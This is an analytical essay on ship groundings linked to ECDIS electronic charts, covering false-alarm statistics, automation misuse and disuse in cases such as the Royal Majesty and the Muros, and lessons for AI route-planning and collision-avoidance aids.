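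All three counts come from large passenger ships with a lot of equipment and, at Gibraltar, four people on the bridge. None comes from a small cargo ship with one officer on watch, like the Muros or the Kaami. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million events from 11 ships, but these are machinery alarms from engine room systems.

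### Why a good alarm is usually false

A "false" ECDIS alarm often comes from a system that is working correctly. The system may have detected that the ship is about to cross its safety contour, even though the water beyond is deep enough. More accurate positioning would not prevent such an alarm, and neither would better detection of danger. By Bayes' rule, when danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the system detects every real danger.

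Suppose that an ECDIS checks the water ahead 10,000 times and that there is a real danger in 1 of every 500 checks. The alarm catches 95% of the dangers, but it also sounds in 10% of the safe checks. (These figures are invented.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No danger | 998 | 8,982 | 9,980 |
| Total | 1,017 | 8,983 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 1,017 alarms are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

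P(danger given alarm) = (0.95 × 0.002) ÷ (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.10 × 0.998) ≈ 0.019

The alarm sounds for nearly every danger, but about 2% of alarms signal a real one. Dangers are so rare that a modest error rate on the many checks made when the ship is safe produces far more false alarms than there are real ones.

Making the alarm sensitive enough to catch all 20 dangers would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.9% to 2.0%. If it instead sounded in only 1% of safe checks, about 16% of alarms would be real. But a designer who fears missing a shoal will usually accept more false alarms, as does the rule that moves the safety contour to the next deeper line.

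An officer on this imaginary ship would hear about 54 alarms for every real one. If each alarm were independent of the others, roughly four officers in ten would hear no real one among their first 50. In practice, alarms come in clusters, often several for the same bank, so an officer might go much longer without a real one. Most officers would conclude from experience that the alarm means nothing.

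They would be wrong, though, because in this example an alarm raises the chance of danger more than ninefold, from 0.2% to 1.9%. If each alarm takes half a minute to check, an officer finds a real danger for every 27 minutes of checking, which is a small effort compared with losing a ship. When a working alarm stays quiet, the chance of danger falls to about 1 in 9,000. An officer who has muted the alarm loses that reassurance but may not notice.

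Officers expect an alarm to be false because so few are real. Whether it is sensible to ignore one also depends on what else the officer has to do and who else is watching.

### Harbour approaches and lone night watches

If each alarm took half a minute to handle, an officer at Gibraltar would have spent about 30 minutes of every hour on alarms. In the open sea, at the alarm rates on the two sister ships, an officer would spend between two and seven minutes an hour on them.

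Checking alarms is therefore most burdensome in confined waters, where it often has little benefit. With a pilot on board, good visibility and a buoyed channel, the bridge team steers mainly by eye and uses the ECDIS as a check. Several people are already watching the nearest shoal, so even a real alarm may add no new information. DMAIB calls the alarms in this setting a hazardous distraction. Silencing them can be sensible if the team is keeping watch and someone turns the sound back on afterwards. AMSA's *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* accepts that crews may have to limit alarms to avoid overload, but insists that they first understand what they are disabling.

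A lone officer on a coastal passage at night has less reason to silence alarms and more need for them. Alarms are less frequent, the officer is less likely to be looking at the screen, and nobody else will catch a mistake. The British and Danish investigators found it difficult to understand why anyone would disable or routinely dismiss alarms in these conditions. The conditions are not unusual. In MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), 20 of 81 completed investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts involved a sole watchkeeper at night or in restricted visibility, a disabled watch alarm, or both.

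Part of the answer may be that the lone officer often does not decide to silence or ignore the alarms. On the ships that grounded, the sound was usually left off all the time, as it was across Condor's fleet. Crews had turned it off near the harbour, where that made sense, or nobody remembered turning it off, and it stayed off in open water because restoring it took effort and nothing seemed wrong without it.

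A crew that turns off the ECDIS sound to escape cross-track alarms in port also won't hear the safety contour alarm at sea. In a guide to ECDIS alerts, ADMIRALTY (2026), the UK Hydrographic Office's chart brand, describes the safety contour as the main automatic alarm that must sound while a ship follows its route.

Some officers leave the sound on but dismiss each alarm unread, probably out of habit. An officer who has pressed the same button dozens of times during a departure may press it again at three in the morning without reading the message. The Muros's second officer did something similar when she closed her list of more than 3,000 route-check warnings.

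False alarms, too, are only part of the explanation. The bridge watch alarm doesn't detect shoals or traffic, so it can hardly give false warnings about them. Yet 24% of respondents to the Shipowners' Club survey said they seldom or never switched it on, and the BBC Marmara's crew left theirs off because resetting it was a nuisance. Some officers would probably silence an ECDIS alarm for the same reason, even if far fewer of its warnings were false.

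## Is over-reliance the right name for what went wrong?

Over-reliance means depending on an aid more than its performance or set-up justifies, and it is the right name for about half of what went wrong. Officers on the ships that grounded often depended heavily on the ECDIS display of the ship's position on its track, which fits the definition. But they often did nearly the opposite with the functions that warn of danger, making little use of the alarms and the route check.

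Investigators and insurers have also blamed officers' lack of competence and the system's poor design. The diagnosis affects whether the remedy should be to tell officers to trust the system less, teach them to use it, or change it.

### Misuse, disuse and complacency

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a task leaves a person to watch the machine, which people do badly, and to take over when it fails, with skills that have faded from lack of practice. DMAIB found the same problem at sea, where officers are supposed to take over if the ECDIS fails but are losing their skill with paper charts.

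In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed terms that researchers still use. "Misuse" is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is the neglect of automation, commonly because of false alarms. Designers and managers commit "abuse" when they automate a job without considering how people will then perform, and this can encourage both misuse and disuse.

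Two narrower terms describe kinds of misuse. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than one should, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means letting the system's output replace one's own search for evidence, so that an officer acts on a wrong indication or misses a danger that the system doesn't flag. (MAIB's "complacency" on the Commodore Clipper meant growing used to risk, which can happen without any automation.)

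In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This fits the CFL Performer, whose second officer was preparing audit paperwork during his watch. It fits the Ovit less well, because the chief officer had almost nothing else to do for two hours. Either complacency also occurs on idle watches or he had some other problem.

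### The Royal Majesty

The classic maritime case of over-reliance happened before ships had to carry an ECDIS. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Its officers thought the ship was in the traffic lanes, 17 miles from where it grounded. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

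About an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart at the connector. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The autopilot steered by this estimate and no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west. The drift averaged only about half a knot:

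17 nautical miles ÷ 33 hours ≈ 0.5 knots

The receiver did give a warning, chirping for one second and displaying "SOL" and "DR" in small characters. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer of the watch sat, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm.

The autopilot had a loud alarm of its own, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 m from the autopilot's dead-reckoning position. Once the GPS receiver was dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed almost exactly, however far the ship drifted. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark.

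The officers had learned from experience to expect GPS trouble to be obvious. In earlier episodes the map on the radar screen had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm silent, so they probably saw no reason to doubt the position. They relied on the alarm, which was a backup, and stopped reading the receiver's own display, which was the primary indication. The NTSB calls this a "primary/backup inversion", a term from aviation research.

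They did plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took each position from the same GPS receiver. A second receiver, which used the land-based Loran-C radio system, showed the correct position at the grounding site and had probably worked throughout. The echo sounder's alarm depth was set to 0 m, the harbour setting. At the usual setting of 3 m, the alarm might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

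Evidence from outside the screen didn't change anyone's mind either. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes, but it was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports but did not act on them.

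NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display", which is a very clear case of automation bias. But in its statement of probable cause, NTSB also blamed the company for not training its officers adequately, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer for ignoring the clues. NTSB did not try to estimate how much each factor contributed, and it could hardly have done so from this accident, since all the factors were present at once.

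### Would other officers have noticed?

An experiment can isolate the loss of a position from the other problems on a particular ship. In *Identification of Weak Links in the ECDIS* (2021), Pipchenko, Burenkov and colleagues tested 105 deck officers on bridge simulators at the maritime academy in Odesa. The officers averaged almost 22 years at sea, and all had completed the mandatory general ECDIS course.

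Each officer took a 236 m car carrier eastwards through the Singapore Strait in daylight and good visibility, with five other ships under way. Within a few minutes the instructors cut off both position sensors without warning. The ship's position, course and speed over the ground disappeared from the display, but the radar still worked. Officers who failed tried again, up to three times.

| Result | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
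|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grounding | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss with a ship or hazard | 89 | 10 | 2 |
| Safe passage | 12 | 81 | 10 |
| Officers taking part | 105 | 93 | 12 |

On the first attempt, 88% of the officers paid no attention to the failure until the last moment, about 15 minutes into the exercise. On the second, 87% of those who had failed the first got through safely. Instructors may have coached them in between, but the improvement suggests that most could already navigate without GPS and had not noticed that they needed to, which looks much more like complacency than ignorance.

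The experiment doesn't show that ECDIS made the officers complacent, because it had no comparison group using paper charts. It also left out the mandatory alarm for a failed positioning system, which might well have alerted many of them. But on a ship with the alarm's sound off, they would have been in much the same situation as in the simulator.

### A correct position on an unsafe track

The Royal Majesty's officers trusted an incorrect position. The officers of the Ovit and the Muros had the correct position but wrongly assumed that a ship on its track must be safe.

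Whether over-reliance is the right name matters in practice, because the usual advice against it is to check the ship's position by a second, independent method. That check would have saved the Royal Majesty but would not have helped the Ovit, because a radar fix would have confirmed that the Ovit was close to its track.

The officers neglected the functions that could have shown the track to be unsafe. DMAIB found the same combination on ships that had not grounded, where users were sceptical of alerts and other functions they didn't understand, "while at the same time having unfounded confidence in the reliability of information displayed". In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, officers were misusing one part of the ECDIS and disusing another.

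Researchers tend to illustrate the two problems with examples from different workplaces. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses the Royal Majesty as an example of too much trust, and paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers as an example of too little. On an ECDIS the two problems probably reinforce each other. The position display makes muting the alarms seem harmless, and an officer who has muted them has little to rely on except the displayed position.

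Some groundings don't fit this description. The Commodore Clipper's team steered mainly by eye and relied on the master's mental arithmetic, so the only ECDIS problem was disuse. Two similar cases, the CSL Thames and the container ship Umm Salal, are on DMAIB's list of 15 groundings to which the use or configuration of ECDIS contributed. Nobody was monitoring the ECDIS on either ship. The Umm Salal grounded off Malaysia in 2017 while the officer was concentrating on other ships.

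The same list has a clearer example of over-reliance, because the officers trusted information that was false, as on the Royal Majesty. In 2016 the Nova Cura hit a reef in the Mytilini Strait that the Greek ENC showed in the wrong place. The master and the navigator had noted that the survey quality there was ungraded, but the modern look of the ECDIS obscured how unreliable the chart data was.

The Australian patrol vessel Roebuck Bay hit a charted reef off Queensland in 2017 after an officer had revised the route. The navigator wrongly believed that the ECDIS would not save a route that crossed a charted danger. Officers can evidently over-rely on safeguards too, at least if they misunderstand how they work.

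The masters, managers and deep-sea pilots who complained to DMAIB of over-reliance usually meant simply that officers looked at the screen instead of out of the window. The investigators on board didn't find that officers spent whole watches looking at the screen, even when the officers sat beside it almost continually. Officers crossing the Bay of Biscay seldom looked at the ECDIS, because the display hardly changed. They concentrated on it when there was more to see. Some said they had more time to look outside because they no longer had to walk to the chart table to plot positions.

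Officers may have looked out of the window more than usual because an accident investigator was on the bridge. Time spent looking at the screen is also a poor measure of over-reliance, because an officer in the middle of the Bay of Biscay may depend on the system completely while hardly glancing at it.

### Could the officers use the system?

Lack of competence would explain the neglected safeguards more simply. An officer who doesn't understand the safety contour can't set it properly or make much sense of its alarms.

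There is plenty of evidence that many officers don't understand ECDIS. DMAIB found that users could confidently load a route, plot waypoints and zoom, but that most struggled to explain the safety settings, alerts or sensor inaccuracies. Some who planned voyages didn't know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth. Many couldn't remember what their general ECDIS course had covered. Structured learning seemed to stop once a user could manage daily tasks.

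Tests ashore support the same conclusion. Between 2018 and 2020, Pipchenko and colleagues also assessed 875 officers who had all taken the mandatory general course. The officers planned a short route of five or six legs, calculated a safety depth and set up the display. In every rank, the most common error was misreading chart symbols, including symbols for hazards. Second officers, who normally plan the voyages, made the fewest errors. Third officers usually handled the software better than masters and chief officers but were poor at judging whether a route was safe.

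One marine insurer, the UK P&I Club, largely accepts this explanation. Its *ECDIS-related accidents and the human element* attributes these accidents mainly to user error or poor watchkeeping, not to technical problems in the ECDIS. The common errors it lists include failing to use the alarms, the guard zone and the route check. But an officer may leave a function unused out of ignorance or annoyance, or because somebody has locked it. The club's only detailed example is the Muros, where a password kept the officers from changing the depth settings.

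This explanation is weakest for the Muros, because its second officer handled the ECDIS well when investigators watched her. It is nearly as weak for the Commodore Clipper, because its officers were trained on the ship's own ECDIS model and the master could just as easily have forgotten about squat when using a paper chart.

The Ovit is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Its officers also had both kinds of training, but MAIB found them unable to use the system effectively. This suggests that the cause was a lack of competence rather than a lack of training. The two are hard to separate on the CFL Performer, where the officers had no ECDIS training.

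Blaming incompetence also becomes circular if an unsuitable setting is enough to prove it, because incompetence will then explain every grounding with an unsuitable setting. Avoiding this requires a separate test of what the officers knew, like the investigators' session with the Muros's second officer. DMAIB's list mentions poor knowledge of the system in only four of the 15 groundings. The true figure is probably higher, since the CFL Performer isn't one of the four.

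### How much was the design to blame?

Design best explains why officers embraced one function and abandoned others. According to DMAIB, electronic chart systems had proved the value of continuous position plotting before IMO made it mandatory. But DMAIB suspects that designers automated the unpopular alarms because the technology allowed it, without fully testing how they would work in pilotage, with small crews or with sparse depth data. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse of automation, and it led to the mixture of misuse and disuse that they predicted.

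Poor design also explains why similar problems appeared on ships with different crews and owners. Officers had to enter safety settings in menus they seldom used, and the chart sometimes couldn't display those settings. *On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge*, a paper on the Royal Majesty, argues more generally that computerisation may not have reduced the potential for failure in navigation and seems to have opened "new pathways to breakdown". The agreement between the Royal Majesty's two positions was a failure of this kind, which could not have happened to a navigator plotting by hand from landmarks.

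DMAIB traces over-reliance partly to the system's usual reliability. Officers who check the position by other means seldom find a discrepancy, so some come to see the check as counterproductive. Only those who had experienced chart errors, or a GPS failure without warning, fully appreciated why it was needed. This explanation is plausible and agrees with NTSB's suggestion that the Royal Majesty's officers had come to believe, after three and a half years of good GPS performance, that they didn't need a second source. But neither investigation compared officers using more reliable equipment with officers using less reliable equipment, so the explanation remains an inference.

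Bad design can't be the whole cause, because some officers use the same kind of equipment expertly. DMAIB found most of its expert users on cruise ships and tankers whose owners provided extensive training. Most users were also satisfied with their current model. Some failures would have happened with almost any design. The Ovit's master could have looked at the route before sailing, and the BBC Marmara's second officer had been drinking.

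Designers can also do only so much about reliance that comes from reliability, since nobody wants a less reliable position display just to keep officers alert. DMAIB suggests that an ECDIS should automatically check its position against several other systems. Officers would then probably rely on it even more, but with better reason, so over-reliance in the strict sense would decrease. The check would have to use independent sources, unlike the Royal Majesty's autopilot, which compared two estimates from the same instruments.

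DMAIB doubts that criticising officers for over-reliance will change much if the cause lies in the design. The grounding of the Royal Majesty provides a little evidence for this. The autopilot's manual warned that if the system performed faultlessly, "it could happen that the navigator loses interest" in overseeing it. The master testified that he had read all the manuals before he joined the ship.

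## Which lessons carry over to AI route-planning aids?

Most voyage-planning lessons carry over to AI route planners, though several apply only by analogy. Several of the grounded ships were following an unsafe track that nobody had independently checked. A route planner draws the track for the officers, and some products also check it. This could prevent similar groundings, because software can examine every leg even when the master changes the plan late at night. It could also give officers less reason to look at the route themselves.

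### From a chart to a route

Much of an "AI" route planner is conventional optimisation, and machine learning often supplies only an estimate within it. *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (2026), a research review, describes planners that estimate fuel use either from physics or from a model fitted to data. A typical planner works in five steps:

1. The officer or the company enters the ship's draught, speed and minimum under-keel clearance. The software loads charted depths, weather forecasts and sometimes traffic data.
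2. The software divides the sea into a grid or network and removes the parts that are too shallow or too close to land.
3. It gives each move between neighbouring points a cost in time, fuel or risk.
4. A search finds the cheapest series of moves between the ports. One common method, A*, always extends the partial route with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated cost to the destination. If the estimate is never too high, the result is the cheapest route on that grid.
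5. The software turns the result into waypoints, speeds and XTD limits, and exports a file for the officer to load into the ECDIS.

MarineLink's *ChartWorld Launches Voyage Planning Platform* describes a commercial product of this kind. The product combines a network of known routes with ENC depths, port databases, weather forecasts and a model of the ship to produce a "pre-checked route" that any ECDIS can import.

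*Trans-Arctic route feasibility on a pan-Arctic grid under bathymetric and sea-ice constraints* (2025) treats a grid cell as open to ships only if the water is at least 20 m deep. The grid points are half a degree apart, which is 30 nautical miles from north to south, and the planner interpolates the depth at the centre of each cell. A shoal between two centres might not affect the result. This method is reasonable for comparing routes across the Arctic Ocean but would be useless in the Dover Strait.

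Other planners weigh the risk of shallow water against other risks. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) combines seven inputs, including depth, distance to shore and nearby traffic, into the probability of a hazardous event at each point. In its case study, a model of a 36 m research vessel enters a harbour at about 6 knots. The planner starts a new search as soon as the last one ends, so the route changes as other vessels move. Weighing risks is more flexible than using a fixed depth limit, but it makes it harder for an officer to tell what depth is too shallow.

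### The Commodore Clipper's shoal

The Commodore Clipper's grounding shows how much can depend on a single number in the first step. Suppose a planner had used the company's safety-depth formula to decide whether the ferry could cross the shoal, which had a charted depth of 5.2 m.

| What the planner includes | Required charted depth | 5.2 m shoal |
|---|---|---|
| Draught, clearance and tide | 5.0 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 5.1 m | Accepted |
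| The same, with squat | 5.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 6.3 m | Rejected |
| The same, with squat and survey error | 5.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 7.5 m | Rejected |

If the planner leaves out squat, it calculates 10 cm of clearance over the shoal and accepts the route. The master made the same mistake in his head, but the planner would repeat it on every passage and on every ship with the same setting.

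An optimiser is also more likely than a person to turn such a mistake into an unsafe route. An officer drawing a track by hand will usually leave some room around a shoal, even without calculating how much the ship needs. A search for the fastest route will use any water the limit allows, so if the limit is wrong and crossing the shoal saves time, the route will cross it.

With the right inputs, the planner would have done better than the ECDIS. It could have compared each charted depth with 6.3 m instead of relying on the chart's 10 m contour. It could also have recalculated for the tide. Even with the allowance for survey error, the shoal became safe to cross once the tide reached 8.4 − 5.2 = 3.2 m, roughly two hours after low water that day. The planner could then have compared waiting with taking the longer route through the Big Russel, which would have added about 13 minutes at 18 knots.

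Designers know about squat, and *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) names it among the hazards of shallow water. But it is awkward to include in route planning because it depends on speed, which some planners choose last. *MUTE-DSS* (2025), a system for reducing underwater noise, finds the waypoints first and then optimises the speed along them. A planner built this way has to check the depths again after setting the speeds, or it may approve a shallow leg at a low speed and then assign a higher one, which increases squat.

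### How strong is the evidence for each lesson?

| Lesson from the ECDIS groundings | Evidence that it applies to route planners |
|---|---|
| An unsafe route can look finished | One trial and one accident |
| Nobody on the bridge sees the settings | Analogy, with one accident that comes close |
| Old surveys can hide a shoal | One accident |
| Officers leave the checking to the software | Analogy with an ECDIS accident |
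| Officers close long hazard lists unread | Analogy |

ECDIS Ltd, a training company, tested automatic route creation. Its managing director, Hull (2024), reports in a sponsored article, *Astro to AI*, that the software was extremely quick and kept routes clear of the safety contour. But it sometimes produced 90-degree turns at 20 knots or took the ship over a buoy. It also ignored the weather, fishing grounds and regular ferry routes. Hull still thought that the software was safe and that officers should mostly trust it, because they could correct these faults by hand. Officers can easily spot an impossible turn, but they need to know the area to notice that a track crosses a fishing ground. Hull doesn't state how many routes the company tried, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

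The cargo ship Trinity Bay grounded on the Great Barrier Reef in January 2021. Its operator was trialling a draft passage-planning tool, and errors in the tool put the new route close to one charted danger and, about an hour later, directly over another, Harrington Shoal. *Voyage planning errors, spurious false alarms contribute to cargo ship grounding*, a summary by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, adds that the ship's electronic chart system had no automatic route check. The errors were in the tool's waypoint data, according to The Maritime Executive's *Faulty Data and Reliance on ECS Result in Cargo Ship's Grounding*. Neither account mentions AI, but the case is relevant because the officers received a finished route from a tool instead of drawing it themselves.

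Nobody checked the Ovit's route before the ship sailed. By contrast, the Trinity Bay's master had told the watchkeeping officers to evaluate the new plan during an earlier voyage, and they found no significant concerns (GeoGarage, 2023). It may be harder to find a mistake in a complete, plausible route than to avoid making it, though one accident can't establish that.

### Settings and surveys

The Muros's officers could not change their depth settings, and with a route planner the settings may not be on the ship at all. OneOcean's *From obligation to advantage*, marketing for a planning product, says that staff ashore can set clearance policies and squat formulas for a whole fleet. This could have helped the Commodore Clipper, whose master forgot squat. But a wrong formula would affect every ship at once, and officers who had never seen it would find it hard to notice the error.

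The closest real case is the grounding of the bulk carrier Indian Partnership off Indonesia in April 2023, while it was carrying bauxite from Australia to China. A voyage-optimisation company had prepared the route for the southbound voyage, when the ship was empty and had a draught of about 8.9 m. For the return, the crew reversed the track, although the draught was now 18.2 m. MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Indian Partnership* (2024) found that the planning for both voyages had left out relevant information from the charts and publications.

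The draught was only part of the problem, because the charted depth of about 60 m was ample for either voyage. The ship almost certainly struck an uncharted shoal, which the UK Hydrographic Office has since marked with a reported depth of 18.3 m. On the way south, the ship would have cleared a shoal of that depth by about 9 m. The crew could therefore infer almost nothing from the uneventful first voyage about whether the track was safe for a loaded ship.

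No depth check by a person or software could have found the shoal, because it wasn't on the chart. But the chart showed a survey grade of C there, which meant unexpected depths were possible. Maritime Professional describes planning software that already takes these grades into account when calculating under-keel clearance. But even a fixed allowance of 10 m would have left the leg approved here. Planning software could instead penalize routes that cross poorly surveyed water or pass close to charted shoals. The Indian Partnership's track ran through a three-mile gap between two charted shoals.

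Software can also make a poor survey look better than it is. Hull describes a function that draws no-go areas by interpolating between soundings. The function is fast and doesn't miss a sounding, but its interpolation method is unclear. Where old surveys left few soundings, there is no guarantee where it will place the boundary.

### Who checks the planner?

On 31 May 2025, the bulk carrier Meshka, sailing from Spain to Russia, ran onto a shoal in the Öresund, between Denmark and Sweden. The second officer had run the ECDIS route check and read the results in a table. The voyage had 92 legs, but the table could show only 51, and the ship grounded on leg 55. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026) found that the manual did not mention this limit.

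The master looked at the whole route himself and noticed that some legs crossed water shallower than the safety contour. He assumed there was no danger because he thought the software's route check was complete and would have warned of any. When the contour alarm sounded shortly before the grounding, the bridge team acknowledged it and took no action.

The ship also lacked detailed charts of the strait. A chart-ordering program had generated an approximate route and listed the charts for it, but the crew's order left out the detailed ones, probably by mistake. The ECDIS gave no warning because it had a 1:180,000 chart of the area, and the required notice about more detailed charts covers only charts already installed.

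This case involved an ECDIS, so applying it to AI planners is an analogy, but a fairly close one. WorkBoat365 (2026) reports on an AI-based platform from OneOcean that generates routes and runs safety checks. If both functions use the same chart and depth formula, an error in either will affect both functions. In the Commodore Clipper example, a planner that omits squat would accept the shoal at 5.1 m, and a check using the same formula would accept it too. Importing the route into the ECDIS and running its route check would be a better test, as long as an officer has worked out the ECDIS settings separately.

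Hazard lists, like the one the Muros's second officer closed unread, are the part of the ECDIS that an AI planner could improve most. The planner can steer around most hazards and needs to list only those it couldn't avoid. It could also group them into one expandable warning for each danger area, as a mariner suggested in a gCaptain forum thread about the Muros, *MAIB: ECDIS Safeguards ‘Overlooked, Disabled or Ignored’ in Grounding of Cargo Ship Off England*.

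Frequent replanning could undo this benefit. An officer with one route per voyage has one list of warnings to read, but a planner that revises the route every hour may produce dozens. Officers would probably start accepting the lists unread, as they did with ECDIS alarms. This is a prediction, since nobody seems to have published a count of the warnings an AI planner gives on a real voyage.

### Can language models plan a passage?

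Planners like those described above read depths from chart data and don't need to interpret a picture of a chart. Language models are relevant because captains can now ask them for advice. In December 2025 the forecasting company Weathernews launched a chat assistant that answers captains' questions about weather risks, fuel and speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Weathernews Launches AI-Enabled “SeaNavigator for Master”* (2025).

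*ENC-Bench* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on images of official US charts. In one task, the models had to judge whether a ship of a given draught could pass safely through a marked area. They were right 45% to 66% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Their average was about 60% at intermediate chart scales but close to 50% on both the most and the least detailed views.

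Pyo, Arndt and colleagues (2026), in *ENC-QA*, asked ten smaller models whether a change to a chart mattered for safe navigation. The best was right 62.7% of the time, and again guessing would score 50%. For a subset of the changes, the researchers also varied what they told the models:

| Facts supplied with the charts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| What the objects were | 65.3% |
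| Where they were in relation to each other | 63.9% |
| Both | 81.0% |
| A true but irrelevant fact | 49.7% |

The models evidently had more trouble reading the chart than judging the danger. It may therefore be better to have ordinary software extract the facts from the ENC and leave the language model to interpret them, though these models would still have misjudged one change in five.

Both sets of results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Pyo and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, and used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to mark answers. Progress is also fast. The newest model they tested answered 83% of the questions about direction correctly, compared with 46% for an earlier model in the same series.

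The few published attempts to have AI write a whole passage plan are anecdotes from small boats. In a 2026 issue of PassageMaker, a boat owner describes asking a chatbot for a route from Staten Island to Northport, New York. The chatbot offered "a real captain-level passage plan", but many of the waypoints were on land, and one version of the route went up a highway in Manhattan. The route did not improve after the owner complained. The owner saw the problem as soon as the route was on a chart, but a waypoint over a shoal would have been much harder to spot.

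### What the planner cannot explain

An AI planner's clearest advantage over an officer is that it can check every leg on the most detailed chart available. Splash247's *ECDIS knowledge gaps laid bare in first industry-wide benchmark* reports that nearly half of the bridge teams in an insurer's assessments failed to prioritise the correct chart scale when planning. A planner working at the right scale would have detected that the Muros's track crossed Haisborough Sand. It would have been less help on the Meshka if limited to the charts on board.

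The main disadvantage of an AI route planner is that it may not give a reason an officer can assess. The Muros's master changed the route because he preferred a shorter and more familiar one, which another officer could have challenged. A planner selects a route because its total score is lower than another's. If that score includes only time and a depth limit, the software could show both and the officer could check them. A risk score that combines seven inputs is much harder to question, and an officer who can't question a route can only accept it or start again.

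Seafarers seem to want software to gather and analyse information for route planning, and people to make the decisions, according to *Autonomy aweigh* (Zoubir et al., 2025). ADMIRALTY, which sells charts and planning publications, likewise argues that the aim should not be "to automate professional judgement". But a person with the final decision can still approve an unsafe route, as the Meshka's master did when he accepted one that passed over a shoal.

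An experiment could show whether explaining a route planner's choices helps officers find unsafe legs. Researchers could give officers finished routes, some with a leg over a shoal, explain the planner's choices to half the officers, and count how many unsafe legs each group found. This would be practical, since *Anchoring Autonomy* (2025) has already studied 22 seafarers using an energy-saving route planner in a bridge simulator.

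## Which lessons carry over to AI collision-avoidance aids?

The ECDIS lessons about warning limits, needless alerts and misleading silence carry over well to AI collision-avoidance aids. The lesson about depth carries over to aids that account only for traffic. But the comparison is weaker than for route planners, because other ships, unlike shoals, move and respond.

The bulk carrier CSL Thames ran aground because an officer was avoiding another vessel. On 9 August 2011, it was carrying 28,962 tonnes of aggregates from Scotland to Germany through the Sound of Mull, a channel with little room for a ship of its size. According to MAIB's *Grounding of CSL Thames in the Sound of Mull* (2012), the master handed over to the third officer at 1006 and went to the back of the bridge to send messages.

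At 1010 the third officer saw a sailing vessel on the starboard bow. He wanted to pass with it on his port side, so he began the next planned turn to starboard about a mile early. He then turned past the planned course of 314°. At 1018 he saw another small vessel ahead and turned further, to 324°. The ship struck the bottom at 1025 at about 12 knots, tearing a three-metre crack in the hull.

The ECDIS displayed a guard zone alarm at about 1018, seven minutes before the grounding. The alarm was silent because no device that could sound it was connected to the ECDIS. The screen was to the third officer's right, and he was watching the radar and the view ahead. MAIB thought he might not have heard an alarm anyway, because the master had turned up the music.

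The safety contour was also wrong, at 10 m for a draught of 10.63 m. The ship would touch bottom at a charted depth of:

draught + squat − tide = 10.63 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 10.13 m

The ship would therefore ground just before reaching the contour. On that tide the error was only 13 cm, and the alarm still appeared in reasonable time, so its lack of sound probably mattered more than the contour setting.

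The turn was unnecessary. The radar recording showed that both vessels would have passed clear to starboard if the CSL Thames had kept to its planned track. A good collision-avoidance aid could have shown this to the third officer. It could also have checked the depth along his new course before he turned, which the ECDIS did not do. The ECDIS guard zone extended ten minutes ahead but only one degree either side of the ship's track, so at 12 knots it was two nautical miles long and about 130 m wide at the far end. The ECDIS could therefore detect the shallow water only once the ship was heading for it. An aid that considered only traffic, however, might have recommended the same turn.

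### From radar echo to recommended turn

A typical aid works in five steps:

1. It collects data from several sensors. Radar measures the distance and bearing of anything that reflects its signal. AIS covers only ships that are transmitting. Image-recognition software finds vessels in camera pictures, including small craft without AIS.
2. It works out which echoes, AIS messages and images belong to the same vessel, and tracks that vessel over time. A tracking filter predicts the vessel's next position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. This produces an estimate of its course and speed.
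3. It calculates the closest point of approach (CPA), the least distance at which the two ships will pass, and the time left until then (TCPA).
4. It classifies the encounter under the international collision regulations, known as the COLREGs. When two powered ships meet head-on, both should turn to starboard. When they cross, the one with the other on its starboard side should give way. An overtaking ship should keep clear.
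5. It alerts the officer if the CPA and TCPA are both below set limits, and it may recommend a manoeuvre.

Machine learning matters most in the first two steps. The third is ordinary geometry, which ships' radars already do. If *r* is the other ship's position relative to one's own and *v* is its relative velocity, then:

TCPA = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

Suppose another ship is 4 nautical miles ahead and 0.5 miles to starboard, on the opposite course, and both ships are making 12 knots. The distance ahead shrinks at 24 knots, so the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is 4 ÷ 24 hours, or 10 minutes. The sideways distance doesn't change, so the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) is 0.5 miles.

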